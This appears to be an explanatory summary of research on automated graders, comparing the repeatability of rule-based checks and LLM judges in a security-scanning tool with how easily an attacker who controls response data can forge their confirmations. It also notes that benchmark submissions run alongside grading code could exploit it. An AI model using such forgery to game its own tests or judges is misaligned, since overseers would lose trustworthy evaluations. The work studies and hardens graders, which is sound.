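A grader that always gives the same verdict can still be wrong every time. Ding and colleagues found a set-up that consistently rejected honest work. It kept only the software packages the reference solution needed, and rejected 6 of 15 previously accepted patches in all three runs. The researchers chose tasks where they expected trouble, so 6 in 15 isn't an estimate of how common the problem is.

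*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) compares how repeatable rules and LLM judges are with how easily an attacker could fool them. The paper studies a tool that scans web services for security holes and then decides whether each hole is real. An attacker who controls part of a service's response may be able to make the tool confirm a hole that doesn't exist. Shamim works for OmiCore, which develops the tool, and Fujiyama is an unpaid volunteer there.

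To measure repeatability, the researchers had seven open-weight judges assess 34 cases ten times each. The judges ran locally and always took the most likely token, yet 1.8% of their verdicts changed. Running a judge locally with sampling off therefore doesn't guarantee determinism, although it was enough for Monteuuis and colleagues. The verdicts from the tool's rules never changed.

The rules were still easier to fool. In the main comparison, the rule broke down once the attacker controlled 2% of the response, compared with a median of 50% for the judges. The table compares four ways of making the decision.

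| Grader | Verdicts unchanged on repeat | False confirmations under attack | Recorded findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Majority of six judges | 99.7% | 6% | 55% |
| Rule, with judges as a second chance | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Hardened rule | 100% | 0% | 18% |

The original rule's 100% in the last column was guaranteed, because the tool's own rules determined which findings counted as real. The combination did worst under attack because it confirms a finding if either part does.

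The outcome depended on whether a rule's decision used data that the attacker could write. Nine of the tool's fifteen rules did, and Fujiyama and Shamim fooled all nine. The other six relied on something the attacker couldn't reach, such as a secret value generated for that test, and the attacks on all six failed. Fujiyama and Shamim then predicted the outcome for 16 further rules from the source code alone, before attacking them. They got 13 right under their original assumptions about the attacker. After a wrong prediction, they revised those assumptions to allow the attacker one more ability, and all 16 outcomes then matched.

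They also report 99.9% accuracy on 10,925 rules from a public collection. But about 95% of those rules could be fooled, so predicting "forgeable" for every rule would already have been about 95% accurate.

The hardened rule accepts a finding only if it has evidence from outside the attacker's reach or at least two of the weaker checks agree. This stopped the attacks but missed most of the recorded findings, which usually had only one piece of evidence. Letting the rule refer unclear cases to a person recovered all the missed findings with no false confirmations. However, a person had to review 97% of the attacked cases, though none of the clean ones.

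The evidence is limited because about 84% of the cases came from one application and all the judges were fairly small models, so hosted frontier judges may behave differently. An LLM judge that reads a submission also reads data the attacker wrote, so by the researchers' own criterion it is exposed too, even if it takes more effort to fool.

The protection also depends on who the attacker is. The secret values are safe from an outsider who can only alter a response, but the scanned service receives them. When the researchers treated that service as the attacker, it could exploit every rule in the public collection. A benchmark has the same weakness if a submission runs in the environment that holds the answers or the grading code. Repeating the trial won't reveal this weakness unless a submission tries to exploit it.
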